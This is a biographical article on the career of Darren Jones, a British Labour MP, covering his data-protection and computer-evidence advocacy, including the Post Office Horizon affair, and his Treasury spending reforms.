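# Darren Jones: from technology lawyer to Labour MP and Cabinet Office minister

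## Data-protection lawyer and new MP, 2010 to early 2020

Darren Jones (born 1986) is a British Labour politician who has represented Bristol North West in the House of Commons since 2017. Before that he was a solicitor who advised the telecoms company BT on consumer and privacy law. He later chaired a Commons committee, controlled public spending at the Treasury and served as a senior minister under Keir Starmer. He left the government in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister. The dates below come from The University of Law's *The Rt Hon Darren Jones MP* and Politics.co.uk's profile *Darren Jones*.

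| Dates | Position |
|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | Trainee solicitor |
| 2013–2017 | Solicitor, latterly legal counsel at BT |
| June 2017 | Wins Bristol North West for Labour |
| May 2020 – September 2023 | Chair of the Commons business committee |
| September 2023 – July 2024 | Shadow Chief Secretary to the Treasury (the opposition's spokesman on public spending) |
| July 2024 – September 2025 | Chief Secretary to the Treasury (the minister responsible for public spending) |
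| September 2025 – July 2026 | Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, a new post, and Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, an old title for a senior minister in the Cabinet Office |
| Since July 2026 | Backbencher |

In England and Wales, a solicitor is a lawyer who advises clients and prepares cases; an in-house solicitor works for the organisation he or she advises. A backbencher is an MP who holds no post in the government or in the opposition's front-bench team. Backbenchers can question ministers, make speeches and propose changes to bills, though a government with enough votes can reject those changes. They can also sit on select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs that question ministers and others, take evidence and publish recommendations, but cannot make the government act. Until early 2020 Jones was an opposition backbencher, so he had to rely mainly on persuasion.

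### From Plymouth to BT

Jones first thought of becoming a doctor and took a degree in human bioscience at Plymouth between 2005 and 2008. As president of the students' union he dealt with a law firm as a client, and its lawyers suggested that he might make a good solicitor. Because his degree was not in law, he took a conversion course at the University of the West of England in 2009–10. He then took the legal practice course, the vocational stage of a solicitor's training, at the University of Law in Bristol in 2010–11. He did his two-year training contract at Bond Pearce, now Womble Bond Dickinson, a firm that acted for the Post Office in the litigation over its Horizon accounting system.

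He has worked as a solicitor since 2013. The University of Law's page on him lists him at the firm until 2016 and at BT from 2015. He says there that the firm lent him to the energy company Npower and then to BT's consumer business, so he probably arrived at BT on loan in 2015 and became its employee later.

His work there covered more than data protection. The Legal 500's *In-house to in the house*, an interview from early in his time as an MP, mentions contracts, customers' terms and conditions, risk, regulation and lobbying. First 100 Years, a project on the history of women in law, also lists advertising law and work with European trade bodies that lobbied on EU telecoms legislation. He also helped BT prepare for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that applied from May 2018 and Britain later kept in its own law.

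The GDPR gives people rights over information about them, and each right imposes a duty on whoever holds that information. The *Data Protection Bill Briefing* (2017) from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, lists eight, including the rights to correct data, to erase it and to challenge automated decisions. Under the right of access, anyone may send an organisation a "subject access request", which, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [Lords] (Seventh sitting)* (2018), asks for all the personal information it holds about them. A phone company that receives one has to search its billing records, complaints files and call notes, and reply within a fixed time, normally a month. It needs lawyers as much as engineers to work out beforehand where the data is, who may see it and what the company may lawfully withhold.

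Jones continued to work in law after his election, as a consultant to the technology law firm Kemp Little. He explained to the University of Law that his seat was marginal and he could lose it as quickly as he had won it. "Politics is a contribution and law is my career," he told The Legal 500, adding that he expected to go back, probably to an in-house post.

### Four elections

Jones had been standing for Parliament since before he qualified as a lawyer. The figures are from UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Torridge and West Devon* and, for 2015, 2017 and 2019, from its *General election for the constituency of Bristol North West*.

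| Election | Seat | Votes for Jones | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Torridge and West Devon | 2,917 | 5.3% | Fourth |
| 2015 | Bristol North West | 17,823 | 34.4% | Second, 4,944 behind |
| 2017 | Bristol North West | 27,400 | 50.7% | Won by 4,761 |
| 2019 | Bristol North West | 27,330 | 48.9% | Won by 5,692 |

Jones's win in Bristol North West in 2017 surprised nearly everyone involved. Theresa May had called an early election with Labour far behind in the polls, and according to The Bristol Cable (2017), the party that won nationally had also won the seat at every election since 1974. Jones had not planned to stand and had told his managers so. He changed his mind, partly to argue against Brexit, and ran for Parliament under a BT policy that gives employees a month's leave on full pay. He assured his managers that he would be back in four weeks, but he had to report to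 Westminster on the Monday after the election and could not work his notice.

Jones gained 9,577 votes between 2015 and 2017, while the Conservative vote in the seat fell by only 128. In 2019 he lost 70 votes and the Conservatives lost about a thousand, so his majority grew even though his share of the vote fell.

### The Data Protection Bill

As a new MP, Jones returned to his old subject, data protection. The GDPR was due to take effect on 25 May 2018, and the government had a bill before Parliament to fill in the choices that the EU had left to each country, set rules for police and intelligence data, and prepare for Brexit. When the Commons first debated the bill, on 5 March 2018, Jones pointed out that the GDPR itself was not in it and that, as far as he knew, the House had never debated the GDPR. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [Lords]* (2018) reproduces his remarks from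 the official record.

He then joined his first bill committee, the temporary group of MPs that went through the bill line by line. His opening argument concerned "adequacy", the European Commission's finding that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. Labour wanted to copy the EU charter's right to the protection of personal data into British law. In Street Guide's *Data Protection Bill [Lords] (First sitting)* (2018), Jones argued that the GDPR rests on that right, that EU judges had looked to it when they considered an agreement with Canada, and that they would do the same with Britain. He said the UK accounted for 11% of global data flows, and that 70% of that went to or from the EU.

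Mike Wood, a Conservative, objected that the European Convention on Human Rights, which Britain was keeping, already covered data protection through its right to private life. Jones conceded the point about the case law but criticised the convention's wording. A right to respect for one's "home and his correspondence", he said, "does not sound very modern or digital to me". Margot James, the minister, thought the new right unnecessary and feared unforeseen consequences.

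His own main proposal came on 22 March, and Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [Lords] (Eighth sitting) Debate* (2018) has the full text. New clause 17 would have obliged ministers to appoint an independent board on the ethics of personal data. The government was already setting up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which Jones welcomed, but he saw two weaknesses in it. Its job advertisements dwelt on making Britain the best place for AI businesses, with ethics some way behind. And because no statute required the centre to exist, a later minister could lose interest in it or the Treasury could cut its money. (Seven years on, deciding what the Treasury cut was his job.)

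The board would have written a code of practice with the Information Commissioner, the data-protection regulator, and any organisation that ignored the code would have faced a fine. Jones presented the board more modestly, as a body to "understand, educate and inform". James replied that the new centre would deal with most of his concerns and invited him to help shape it. Jones withdrew the clause without a vote, in return, he said, for her "warm words of co-operation".

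In the same sitting he backed proposals on biased algorithms. Companies resist publishing their code because it has commercial value, but he argued that the people who write an algorithm's rules and choose its data could be legally required to consider equality law before they start. He also sat on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was examining the same problem. The committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018) appeared on 23 May, the same date as the Data Protection Act.

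Written questions, which departments have to answer, may have been Jones's most effective tool as a backbencher that spring. He used them to establish that the government had given commercial bodies, including newspapers, access to the national pupil database. Liam Byrne, who led for Labour on the Bill, credited him with exposing a "minor scandal".

He was scathing about the finished law. Decision Marketing's *'Inadequate' Data Protection Bill is 'already out of date'* quotes a blog post in which he called it rushed and complained that Conservative MPs had rejected sensible improvements without engaging with them, and had just read out what civil servants handed them. The complaint about engagement is hard to reconcile with new clause 17, where the minister did engage and Jones chose not to force a vote. His criticism of the law's substance is stronger. He thought the Act did little about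 how companies exploit data or use algorithms, and that Parliament would have to return to both.

### The facial recognition debate

On 1 May 2019 Jones tried a different route, a Westminster Hall debate on police use of facial recognition. In these debates, held outside the main chamber, an MP raises a subject and a minister must reply, but nobody can call a vote on it. His speech, in Parallel Parliament's *Darren Jones debates involving the Home Office during the 2017-2019 Parliament*, is the best example of his lawyer's method from these years.

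Jones began by explaining how facial recognition works. In live matching, cameras film people as they walk down a high street or into a concert. Software maps each face, turns the map into a numerical code and compares it with images in a database. If the software reports a match, officers can act on it. Police can also take a picture they already have and search stored images for the same face. Police in London, south Wales and Leicestershire had tried facial recognition at public events. *Our response to the Westminster Hall Debate on Facial Recognition*, which the campaign group Privacy International wrote after Jones asked the public for comments, raises the further problem that outsiders often cannot tell who is on a police "watch list" or where the pictures came from.

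Jones then turned to consent. People know when they are giving a fingerprint, but they can walk past a camera without knowing that it is reading their face, so they have no chance to refuse. Jones accepted that police could not warn a terrorist about the camera ahead. But without individual consent, people needed some other protection, and he wanted Parliament to approve rules that would provide it.

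The third step was about the photographs police take when they arrest someone, which stayed on the national database even if the person was never charged. In 2012, in a case brought by two people known as RMC and FJ, the High Court ruled that the police were handling these images unlawfully. The Home Office eventually let innocent people ask for deletion, while forces reviewed their collections over six years. Few people asked, because few knew they could. Forces had no extra money for the reviews, and the minutes of an official oversight board recorded that most "were struggling to comply". The promised computer system for automatic deletion had not arrived. Jones had asked a Home Office minister, Baroness Williams, about it at a select committee hearing a few weeks earlier and, he said, got "stony silence".

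Finally he turned to the law. Specific legislation governs police use of DNA and fingerprints. None governed facial recognition, and the police were relying on general statutes, some of them decades old. The Data Protection Act was new, but Jones, who had helped to scrutinise it, said that the committee had held no specific discussion of the technology. (Louise Haigh, Labour's policing spokeswoman and a member of the same committee, remembered a brief one.)

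Jones went too far when he concluded that there were "no legal bases" and no oversight. Nick Hurd, the policing minister, answered that the police have broad common-law powers, which they must use in line with human rights and data protection law, and that a new board including three independent commissioners was overseeing pilots. His full reply is in Street Guide. It did not refute the narrower claim that no law had been written for this technology, and Hurd admitted that some of the oversight was "not clear enough".

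Hurd also defended police use of biometrics. He cited a murder in a Coventry nightclub, where officers matched pictures taken at the club to a man on the national database and found the victim's blood on his clothes. The man was by then serving a life sentence. Hurd added that DNA had linked more than 32,000 people to crimes in a single year, and that surveys showed the public wanted police to use such tools against serious crime. This is strong evidence for biometrics in general but rather weak evidence for live scanning of crowds, because the Coventry match used existing photographs. Jones objected to keeping innocent people's images in the database, not to searching for a murder suspect.

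The most telling example of live scanning came from Kate Green, whose constituency included the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre near Manchester. About 30 million people visited each year, and six months of live facial recognition there had produced one positive identification. Summing up, Jones described this as "29 million facial scans for one hit". That was an overstatement, because six months at an even rate would mean about 15 million visits, and Green had given no number of scans. One identification is still a poor result for surveillance of that size. Other MPs warned that the software misidentified women and people from ethnic minorities more often.

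Hurd promised Jones that the police would tell everyone in custody about the right to request deletion, and that forces would assess the privacy risks of each live use. He said automatic deletion would take longer because several million images had no reliable link to an arrest record, and staff would have to check them by hand or delete them in bulk. He offered an update over the summer but no bill. Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2019) records another Home Office minister saying the next day that the department was still considering options for a review.

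In January 2020 Jones told ministers in the Commons that the root problem with facial recognition was a biometrics strategy "not fit for purpose", according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Facial Recognition Surveillance Debate* (2020). He had told them much the same the previous May. The legal question was still open under the Labour government, in which Jones became a minister. Westminster Brief's *Police* (2025) reports that the House of Lords heard in July 2025 that existing laws governed police use of the technology and that the government was considering whether "further legal clarity" was needed.

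## Chairing the business committee and questioning computer decisions, 2020 to 2023

In May 2020 Jones became chair of the Commons business committee, the select committee that examines the business department and the industries it deals with. It was called the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee until 2023 and then the Business and Trade Committee. The chair and other members choose what to investigate and whom to question. The government normally replies to their reports within two months, but companies can ignore them.

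Chairs also sit on the Liaison Committee, which questions the Prime Minister. At a hearing in July 2022, Jones told Boris Johnson that members of his cabinet were waiting in Downing Street to tell him to resign. Johnson announced his resignation the next day.

The position carried less weight in an ordinary Commons debate. In September 2020 the American chip company Nvidia was trying to buy Arm, a chip designer based in Cambridge. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022), which collects several years of Jones's speeches on technology, records him asking whether the official review of the takeover would consider the effect of American trade sanctions. The minister, Caroline Dinenage, told him very little, saying she thought it would depend on which grounds the Secretary of State was examining.

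### Royal Mail and the Post Office

The committee examined Royal Mail during a long strike. In January 2023 it asked the chief executive, Simon Thompson, whether managers used location data from postal workers' handheld computers to check how fast they worked, and whether the company was delivering parcels ahead of letters. Thompson denied that either was company policy. Postal workers then sent in evidence that appeared to contradict him, and the committee called him back in February. In a March report, the committee asked Ofcom, the regulator, to investigate whether Royal Mail had broken its legal duty to deliver letters six days a week.

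Ofcom opened an investigation in May and fined the company £5.6 million in November for missing its delivery targets. By then Thompson had announced that he was leaving. The committee's influence on these events is unclear, since Ofcom checks those targets every year and Thompson had been through a bruising dispute with the union. The second hearing is easier to credit to Jones and his colleagues, who made Thompson answer his own workers in public about how the company monitored them.

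The results of the Post Office inquiry matched its recommendations more closely. Horizon had recorded shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office had blamed the sub-postmasters who ran its local branches. A group of 555 of them, led by Alan Bates, sued and reached a settlement in December 2019, but legal costs took most of the money. The Post Office then opened a compensation scheme for people who had not joined the case, so the claimants who had exposed the scandal could end up with less than people who had not sued.

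In February 2022 the committee called for the 555 to receive full compensation as well. The following month the government announced that it would pay for a new scheme. The claimants share the credit because they had been pressing for this themselves, but the committee's report drew ministers' attention to the unfairness when they were ready to act.

### The debate of 10 March 2021

Jones went to Westminster Hall, where he had raised police facial recognition two years earlier, to ask why courts had believed Horizon. Compensation did not address that question. He began by apologising for advertising the wrong start time, and said he would have liked to blame Microsoft Outlook but the mistake was his own.

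He also declared his old law firm's work for the Post Office on Horizon, and said he had not personally acted in the matter. He acknowledged that much of his speech rested on a note from the barrister Paul Marshall, and thanked the legal scholar Stephen Mason and his colleagues for their analysis. Mason had been attacking the law on computer evidence for more than a decade, according to *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on Post Office Scandal, a journalist's blog about the affair.

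Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all relevant times, and that any faults had not affected its output. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, summarises these requirements in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

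The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, advised Parliament to repeal the section because computers had become so complicated that it was increasingly difficult to prove that one had worked. Parliament repealed it in 1999 without replacing it. The courts fell back on judge-made common law, under which they assume that a machine was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the rule for computers similarly.

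Jones said the law presumed "that the computer was always right". This overstates the rule, because a defendant can rebut the presumption. He objected to placing the burden of proof on the person disputing the computer's output. The computer usually belongs to a large company or the state, and that person is an employee, a customer or a citizen who cannot inspect it. Jones called this "an unacceptable imbalance of power".

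Suppose Horizon shows £25,000 in a branch where the sub-postmaster can find only £20,000. The Post Office accuses her of stealing the difference and produces the Horizon figures in court. The old section 69 would have required it to show first that Horizon was working properly, but under the presumption it can rely on the figures unless she gives the court a reason to doubt them.

In principle she needs little evidence. *The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, describes the threshold as low. If she crosses it, the prosecution must prove that the record is reliable to the criminal standard, which means the court has to be sure. But her own records show only that the money does not match. The useful evidence would be error logs, known bugs and complaints from other branches, and the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, hold all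 of that. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* says that defendants in general are unlikely to find the evidence they need without access to the system.

She may also never get to argue about it. Jones described a sub-postmaster, overwhelmed by the errors, who pleaded guilty to false accounting because she could not face the jury trial for theft that the Post Office was threatening. Another woman went to prison when she was eight weeks pregnant. In December 2019, years after both women were convicted, Mr Justice Fraser found in the Bates litigation that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts.

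Jones spoke of the Post Office's failed private prosecution of "more than 1,000 sub-postmasters". Later figures are a little lower. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a reported total of more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, and Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* gives over 900 wrongful prosecutions. Part of the gap may be because some defendants were prosecuted but acquitted. But the Post Office did not bring all the cases itself, so his figure was probably too high for its private prosecutions, though this does not affect his argument.

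Jones said that if the Post Office had been obliged to prove that Horizon was reliable, it would have failed, and sub-postmasters would not have gone to prison. This is plausible but not certain. The Post Office Scandal article states that its author knew of no case involving a sub-postmaster in which anyone had quoted the presumption. That is weaker evidence against Jones's claim than it looks, because lawyers seldom quote an assumption that everyone in court shares, and a defendant who pleads guilty never tests it.

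The old rule could also be a formality. In a comment under the same article, a reader with long experience as an expert witness recalled a well-known case in which a Marks & Spencer store detective had vouched for the computer. If that was enough, the Post Office might have found someone to vouch for Horizon. Prosecutors did at least as much damage as the presumption by failing to disclose what was known about Horizon's faults, and changing the presumption would not have stopped them from withholding it.

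Jones said he was "not suggesting a return to the pre-1999 approach" of section 69, which was sensible given the reason for its repeal. If it was hard to prove in the 1990s that a computer was working, it would be harder with machine-learning systems, whose conclusions even their programmers may be unable to explain. But the same difficulty now fell on the defendant, who knew far less about the system than its owner did. Jones wanted the digital department to refer the whole question to the Law Commission. A justice minister, Alex Chalk, had already raised it with the Lord Chief Justice, who chaired the committee that writes procedural rules for the criminal courts, but Jones thought the problem went well beyond criminal procedure.

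Matt Warman, the digital minister, replied. He agreed that decades-old legislation was perhaps not where the government would want it to be, then listed what the government had done about algorithms: data protection rules on automated decisions, an ethics framework, a guide to buying AI, and guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. Nearly all of this concerned how organisations should design, buy or explain their systems, and none of it changed what a criminal court assumes about a printout. Jones had perhaps caused the confusion by calling his debate "Automatic Computer-based Decisions", even though Horizon only produced the accounts and people at the Post Office decided to prosecute.

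Warman was polite and noncommittal about the request. He said a referral was worth "very serious consideration", but the subject was not in the Law Commission's three-year programme and a review would take considerable time. He suggested that the criminal rules committee, a route Jones had just called too narrow, might act faster once the Court of Appeal had ruled on the Horizon convictions then before it. When Jones rose to answer, the chair told him that half-hour debates allow no right of reply.

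### What became of the presumption

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 Horizon convictions in April 2021, but the legal presumption that computers work correctly stayed in place. The next serious moves to change it came under the Labour government, in which Jones was a Treasury minister. Peers tried to change the law through a data bill in late 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether the rule should change. The call closed that April, and ministers had still not announced a decision almost a year later, when Lord Keen, a Conservative, pointed out the closing date in Parallel Parliament.

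In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, conceded that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants" but objected on practical grounds, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Criminal courts see computer evidence every day, such as text messages, emails, vehicle records and notes from GP surgeries. She argued that the courts could come to a standstill if prosecutors had to prove that every phone and database was working. She saw a much better case for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on a computer's output, which was broadly true of the Horizon cases.

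In March, Chakrabarti proposed a narrower version. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts would have had to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. This met much of Levitt's objection, since few defendants dispute the reliability of routine evidence such as text messages. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, added that France, Germany and India were all stricter than Britain and that their criminal courts had not "ground to a halt".

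Levitt, however, preferred to use court rules. Parallel Parliament records that Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, trusting Levitt to continue the work. Arbuthnot accepted this reluctantly. He said it left in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable when everyone knew that it often was not. He also wanted the minister to look at the civil courts, where the position is different. Mayer Brown notes that Parliament repealed the equivalent civil rule in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it.

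Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, gave a reason for urgency in the same debate. The first appeal over Capture, the system some branches used before Horizon, was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and Parallel Parliament records him complaining that the Post Office was opposing it. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members approved draft rules on computer evidence, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The members shared the concern about requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. The draft was meant to make people comply with two existing sections of a 2003 Act, a much smaller change than removing the presumption. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June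 and mostly in force from 5 October, contained nothing on computer evidence. Five years after Jones asked for a wide review, the government was still relying on the committee he had thought too limited for the job.

### Forensic science, online safety and AI

Jones had more success with a smaller problem, the quality of forensic evidence. He won a place in the ballot that allows backbenchers to introduce their own bills, and his bill became the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021. England and Wales already had a regulator for the laboratories that analyse DNA, drugs and other evidence for the police, but it had no statutory powers and relied on persuasion. The Act gave it power to investigate poor work and order a provider to stop, and required it to write a code of practice. Courts may take a breach of the code into account. Nobody has a comparable power over an accounting system like Horizon,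 even when someone could be imprisoned on the basis of its figures.

The much larger Online Safety Bill was intended to make internet companies protect their users from illegal and harmful material. Jones had sat on the joint committee of MPs and peers that examined the draft. When the Commons debated the bill on 19 April 2022, he was unhappy that ministers had rejected the committee's advice to create an ombudsman for users whose complaints a company had failed to resolve. Ministers had also declined to follow its advice to use the existing children's privacy code as a benchmark for deciding which services to regulate.

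He had two larger objections. Ofcom was to write codes of practice containing much of the practical detail, but companies would not have to follow them. Jones could not see how Ofcom would enforce minimum standards, such as those for checking a user's age, if they were optional. The usual defence is that companies can meet the same legal duty in another way, as the final Act allows. This is reasonable for companies with unusual services, but it gives reluctant companies more room to argue.

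Jones's other objection was that the bill let the Secretary of State intervene in Ofcom's work, which he thought undermined the whole idea of an independent regulator. He warned that governments such as those of China, Russia and Turkey would cite Britain as a precedent for letting ministers decide what people could see online. When the minister shook his head, Jones replied that his committee had taken evidence on the point and that the power was in the bill. Parliament later narrowed the power, but the Online Safety Act 2023 still allows ministers to direct Ofcom to change a code of practice on grounds such as national security and public safety.

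Jones was still enthusiastic about technology. He introduced himself in the 2021 debate as a "technology evangelist" and has also called himself a techno-optimist. He argued for better rights of redress because people would not accept computers making more decisions unless they could challenge the bad ones. He chaired Labour Digital, a think tank close to the party, and the Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which brought together legislators from different countries to discuss how to regulate AI. He also founded and chaired the Interparliamentary Forum on Emerging Technologies, a similar international network. These groups let politicians compare ideas before voting on them, but had no power to make law.

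He also chaired an all-party parliamentary group on the internet and communications whose members included technology companies with a direct interest in legislation. Jones declared that role and his past lobbying for BT when he spoke on telecoms rules in November 2020. Through the group, he and people who understood the systems he wanted to regulate had access to each other.

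## Controlling public spending at the Treasury, 2023 to 2025

Jones left the business committee in September 2023, when Keir Starmer made him Shadow Chief Secretary to the Treasury, an opposition post in which he spoke for Labour on public spending. At the general election on 4 July 2024 he won Bristol North West by 15,669 votes, the seat's largest recorded majority. His share of the vote, 49.6%, had hardly changed since 2019, while the runner-up's had fallen from about 39% to 17%. Starmer appointed him Chief Secretary to the Treasury on 5 July.

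### What the Chief Secretary decides

The Chancellor, then Rachel Reeves, decides how much the government will tax, borrow and spend in total. The Chief Secretary, the Chancellor's deputy, settles how much of that total each department gets. Jones did not set budgets for spending that depends on demand, such as welfare benefits. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, estimates the cost of this spending, and the Chancellor deals with it at a Budget.

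The Chief Secretary also approves large projects. Each department has a "delegated authority limit", and the Treasury must approve any project that exceeds it, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes*. If the limit were £100 million, a department would need permission to buy a £120 million computer system but not an £80 million one. HM Treasury's *Novel, contentious or repercussive spending* says that some proposals need Treasury consent whatever they cost.

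Once the Treasury has agreed, the department spends the money and answers to Parliament for it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the Spending Review* repeats Jones's comparison, from March 2025, that the Treasury works more like a bank than like the company finance department people imagine. It provides money on conditions and then learns rather little about what happened to it, which Jones wanted to change.

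### The 2025 spending review

A spending review fixes departments' budgets in advance. Jones ran a quick one for 2025–26 soon after taking office and disliked it. Ministers sent him bids on Excel spreadsheets, his officials printed them on large sheets of paper, and the two sides argued across a table about whose figures were right. Two weeks after he published the results of the second review, he told the Treasury Committee what he had done differently (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

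Reeves set the total first, at the Budget in autumn 2024 and the spring statement in March 2025. In December 2024 Jones wrote to departments to start the process. Each had to justify its existing spending line by line, which the Treasury calls a zero-based review, and bring in outsiders to challenge its officials. No government had required this for 17 years. Each department also had to find savings of at least 5%. According to City AM's *Spending review*, Jones warned in January that departments that failed to do so would get no money for new projects.

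Mission boards, which brought departments together around Starmer's main priorities, also submitted plans. The Office for Value for Money, a temporary Treasury team of about 15 people, tested the departments' savings plans and sent some back for more work. Departments then formally bid for extra money. Jones got the Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and the government's law officers to discuss their bids together, because decisions about policing and asylum affect the courts. He also showed the Cabinet a dashboard on which ministers could try cutting a colleague's budget, moving the money to their own and seeing how the total changed. Some one-to-one bargaining continued, which he thought unavoidable "unless an AI just decides for us".

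The review, published on 11 June 2025, set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets, which pay for assets such as buildings and equipment, for four. Jones said it added £120 billion of capital spending to the plans Labour had inherited, a total over several years. Chris Coghlan, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, said annual capital spending would rise from £131 billion to £151 billion by 2029–30, with nearly half the increase in the first year. Departments also promised efficiencies worth almost £14 billion a year by 2028–29.

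Health had the most disputed settlement. Its day-to-day budget was to grow by about 3% a year after inflation. According to Bobby Dean, another Liberal Democrat, this accounted for about 90% of the real increase in Whitehall's day-to-day spending. In return, the NHS had to become 2% more productive every year. Dean pointed out that its productivity had fallen by perhaps 17 or 18% since the pandemic, and that its budget had grown by an average of 3.6% a year since the war, faster than under the new settlement. Meg Hillier, the Labour chair, recalled a senior NHS official saying that the service needed 4% a year just to maintain what it already provided.

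Jones answered that the 4% might be based on the old, poor productivity, and that acute hospital services were already beating the 2% target. This is reasonable, but a service recovering from a deep fall can improve quickly for a year or two and then slow down. If the NHS missed its target, other departments' budgets would be the obvious place to look for money.

The committee was also unimpressed by the zero-based review. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had told it that the review showed little sign of leading to important decisions. When Dean asked which programmes had ended, Jones named the National Citizen Service, a youth scheme, and public funding for some advanced apprenticeships. He could not say how much departments had saved by stopping activities, because the published total combined those savings with efficiencies. He defended the review by saying that departments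 had moved money to new priorities before asking for more. That is useful, but much less than MPs might expect from a review of every line of spending.

Jones called doubts about efficiency targets "a perfectly legitimate criticism", given how often governments had missed them, and said that departments that fell short would have to cut something else. He admitted that the figures for local government assumed councils would raise council tax by the full 5%. John Glen, a Conservative who had held Jones's job, asked what the collaboration had changed, since each department would still get its own money and account for it as usual. Jones agreed that the formal arrangements were the same. By October 2026 he was complaining that money intended for missions had ended up with departments, which decided for themselves how to spend it.

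Hillier had asked departments for their bids and understood that they had been told not to share them. Jones, who had complained as an MP about how opaque these decisions were, now argued that ministers needed some private space to negotiate, but he offered to consider working more closely with Parliament. In July, Jones (2025) confirmed in *Major Projects and Programmes* a commitment to publish the business cases for major projects, which would let outsiders examine the reasons for a decision after ministers had made it.

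### Two remarks he had to correct

Jones also had to defend the government in public, and twice did so badly. After the spring statement in March 2025, he compared cuts to Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, with children's pocket money. Reeves said it was "not the right analogy", and he apologised.

On 12 June, the day after the spending review, Jones said on the BBC's *Question Time* that most people in the small boats crossing the Channel were children, babies and women. Another panellist, Zia Yusuf, said 90% were men, and Jones rejected this. The next day he accepted that most were men and said he had been referring to what he saw on one visit to the Border Security Command.

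### Infrastructure and project RESET

In 2025 Jones set up the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA). It combined the National Infrastructure Commission, which advised on the country's long-term needs, with the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which checked whether the government's big projects were on course. The projects authority had been in the Cabinet Office, and Jones told MPs that it moved to the Treasury on 1 June.

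Jones wanted NISTA's experts close to the decisions about money. A project can look like good value on paper and still be impossible to build on time. Jones said he already considered "a design and deliverability assessment" alongside value for money when he gave a project "the thumbs up or down" (Dunton, 2025, *Treasury sets out plans for overhaul of spending and performance data*). NISTA also continues to check projects after approval, including those of the Ministry of Defence, which has a long record of overspending. Its tasks also included helping to test a new kind of business case that considers a railway, housing and a GP surgery in the same area together.

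A week after the spending review, Jones published a ten-year infrastructure strategy. It included money for new hospitals and for rebuilding schools, and longer-term budgets for maintaining public buildings, which he said had a repair backlog of about £45 billion. Harriett Baldwin, a Conservative MP from a flood-prone constituency, pointed out that the strategy had £7.9 billion for flood defences over the decade, while the spending review had £4.2 billion for the first three years. On those numbers, annual spending would fall from £1.4 billion in the first three years to about £0.5 billion in the remaining seven. Jones said he was not aware of any decision to cut it, his official doubted that there was a cut, and they promised to check.

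Jones also began a programme called project RESET to reduce the number of approvals. In *Move fast. Fix things*, a speech he gave in January 2026 after leaving the Treasury, he cited the High Speed 2 railway, where almost every decision went through checks at the railway company, the Department for Transport, the projects authority, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, one after another, and could take up to nine months. In a trial at HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, RESET cut the approvals for a technology programme from 40 to two and saved two to three months.

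The wider changes came after Jones had left the Treasury. It raised most departments' delegated limits for 2026–27, in return for written agreements on how they would work with the Treasury. A later Chief Secretary also planned to cut the list of major projects under central supervision from over 200 to between 80 and 100, according to HM Treasury's *Letter from Chief Secretary to the Treasury*. Jones has a good claim to have started this, but he shares the credit with the Office for Value for Money. HM Treasury's *Reforms to spending control and accountability framework* (2026) presents the changes as a response to that office's final report.

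### Digital services and AI

Jones was enthusiastic about technology and now had money to spend on it. The spending review contained a £3.5 billion "transformation fund" for changes that would save money later. The fund was open to digital projects, but also to children's social care and support for pupils with special needs, so the total is a poor guide to spending on technology. Departments had to match the money and show savings within the review period. The NHS had a separate fund for technology.

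Jones was more careful about savings from digital services than some of his colleagues. The government had estimated that these services could yield £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains, more than three times the efficiencies in the spending review. When an MP asked why the review had left this out, Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, replied that it was a long-term estimate of potential benefits. He was right not to base departments' budgets on it. A year later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed the £45 billion under "hype" in *Rewiring the state* (2026) and said that such claims damaged the government's credibility.

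Jones asked Treasury officials to work with the London School of Economics and other academics on an algorithmic model of preventive spending, to estimate how much the government might eventually save by investing in a few services now. He said the model was "still quite academic". As a small example of a saving, he told MPs that the law officers' departments had replaced some human translation with digital tools. He did not discuss what had happened to the translators.

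### The finance systems

Departments kept their own records of spending and performance and sent the Treasury figures in spreadsheets and letters. In March 2025 Jones announced his most ambitious digital project, which he described as "very niche". The Treasury would build a single interface on top of departments' systems. By 2028–29 it would show ministers in real time which programmes were overspending and which were delivering, and AI would help officials spot trouble early. In return, the Treasury would ask departments for fewer reports and let them make more decisions themselves.

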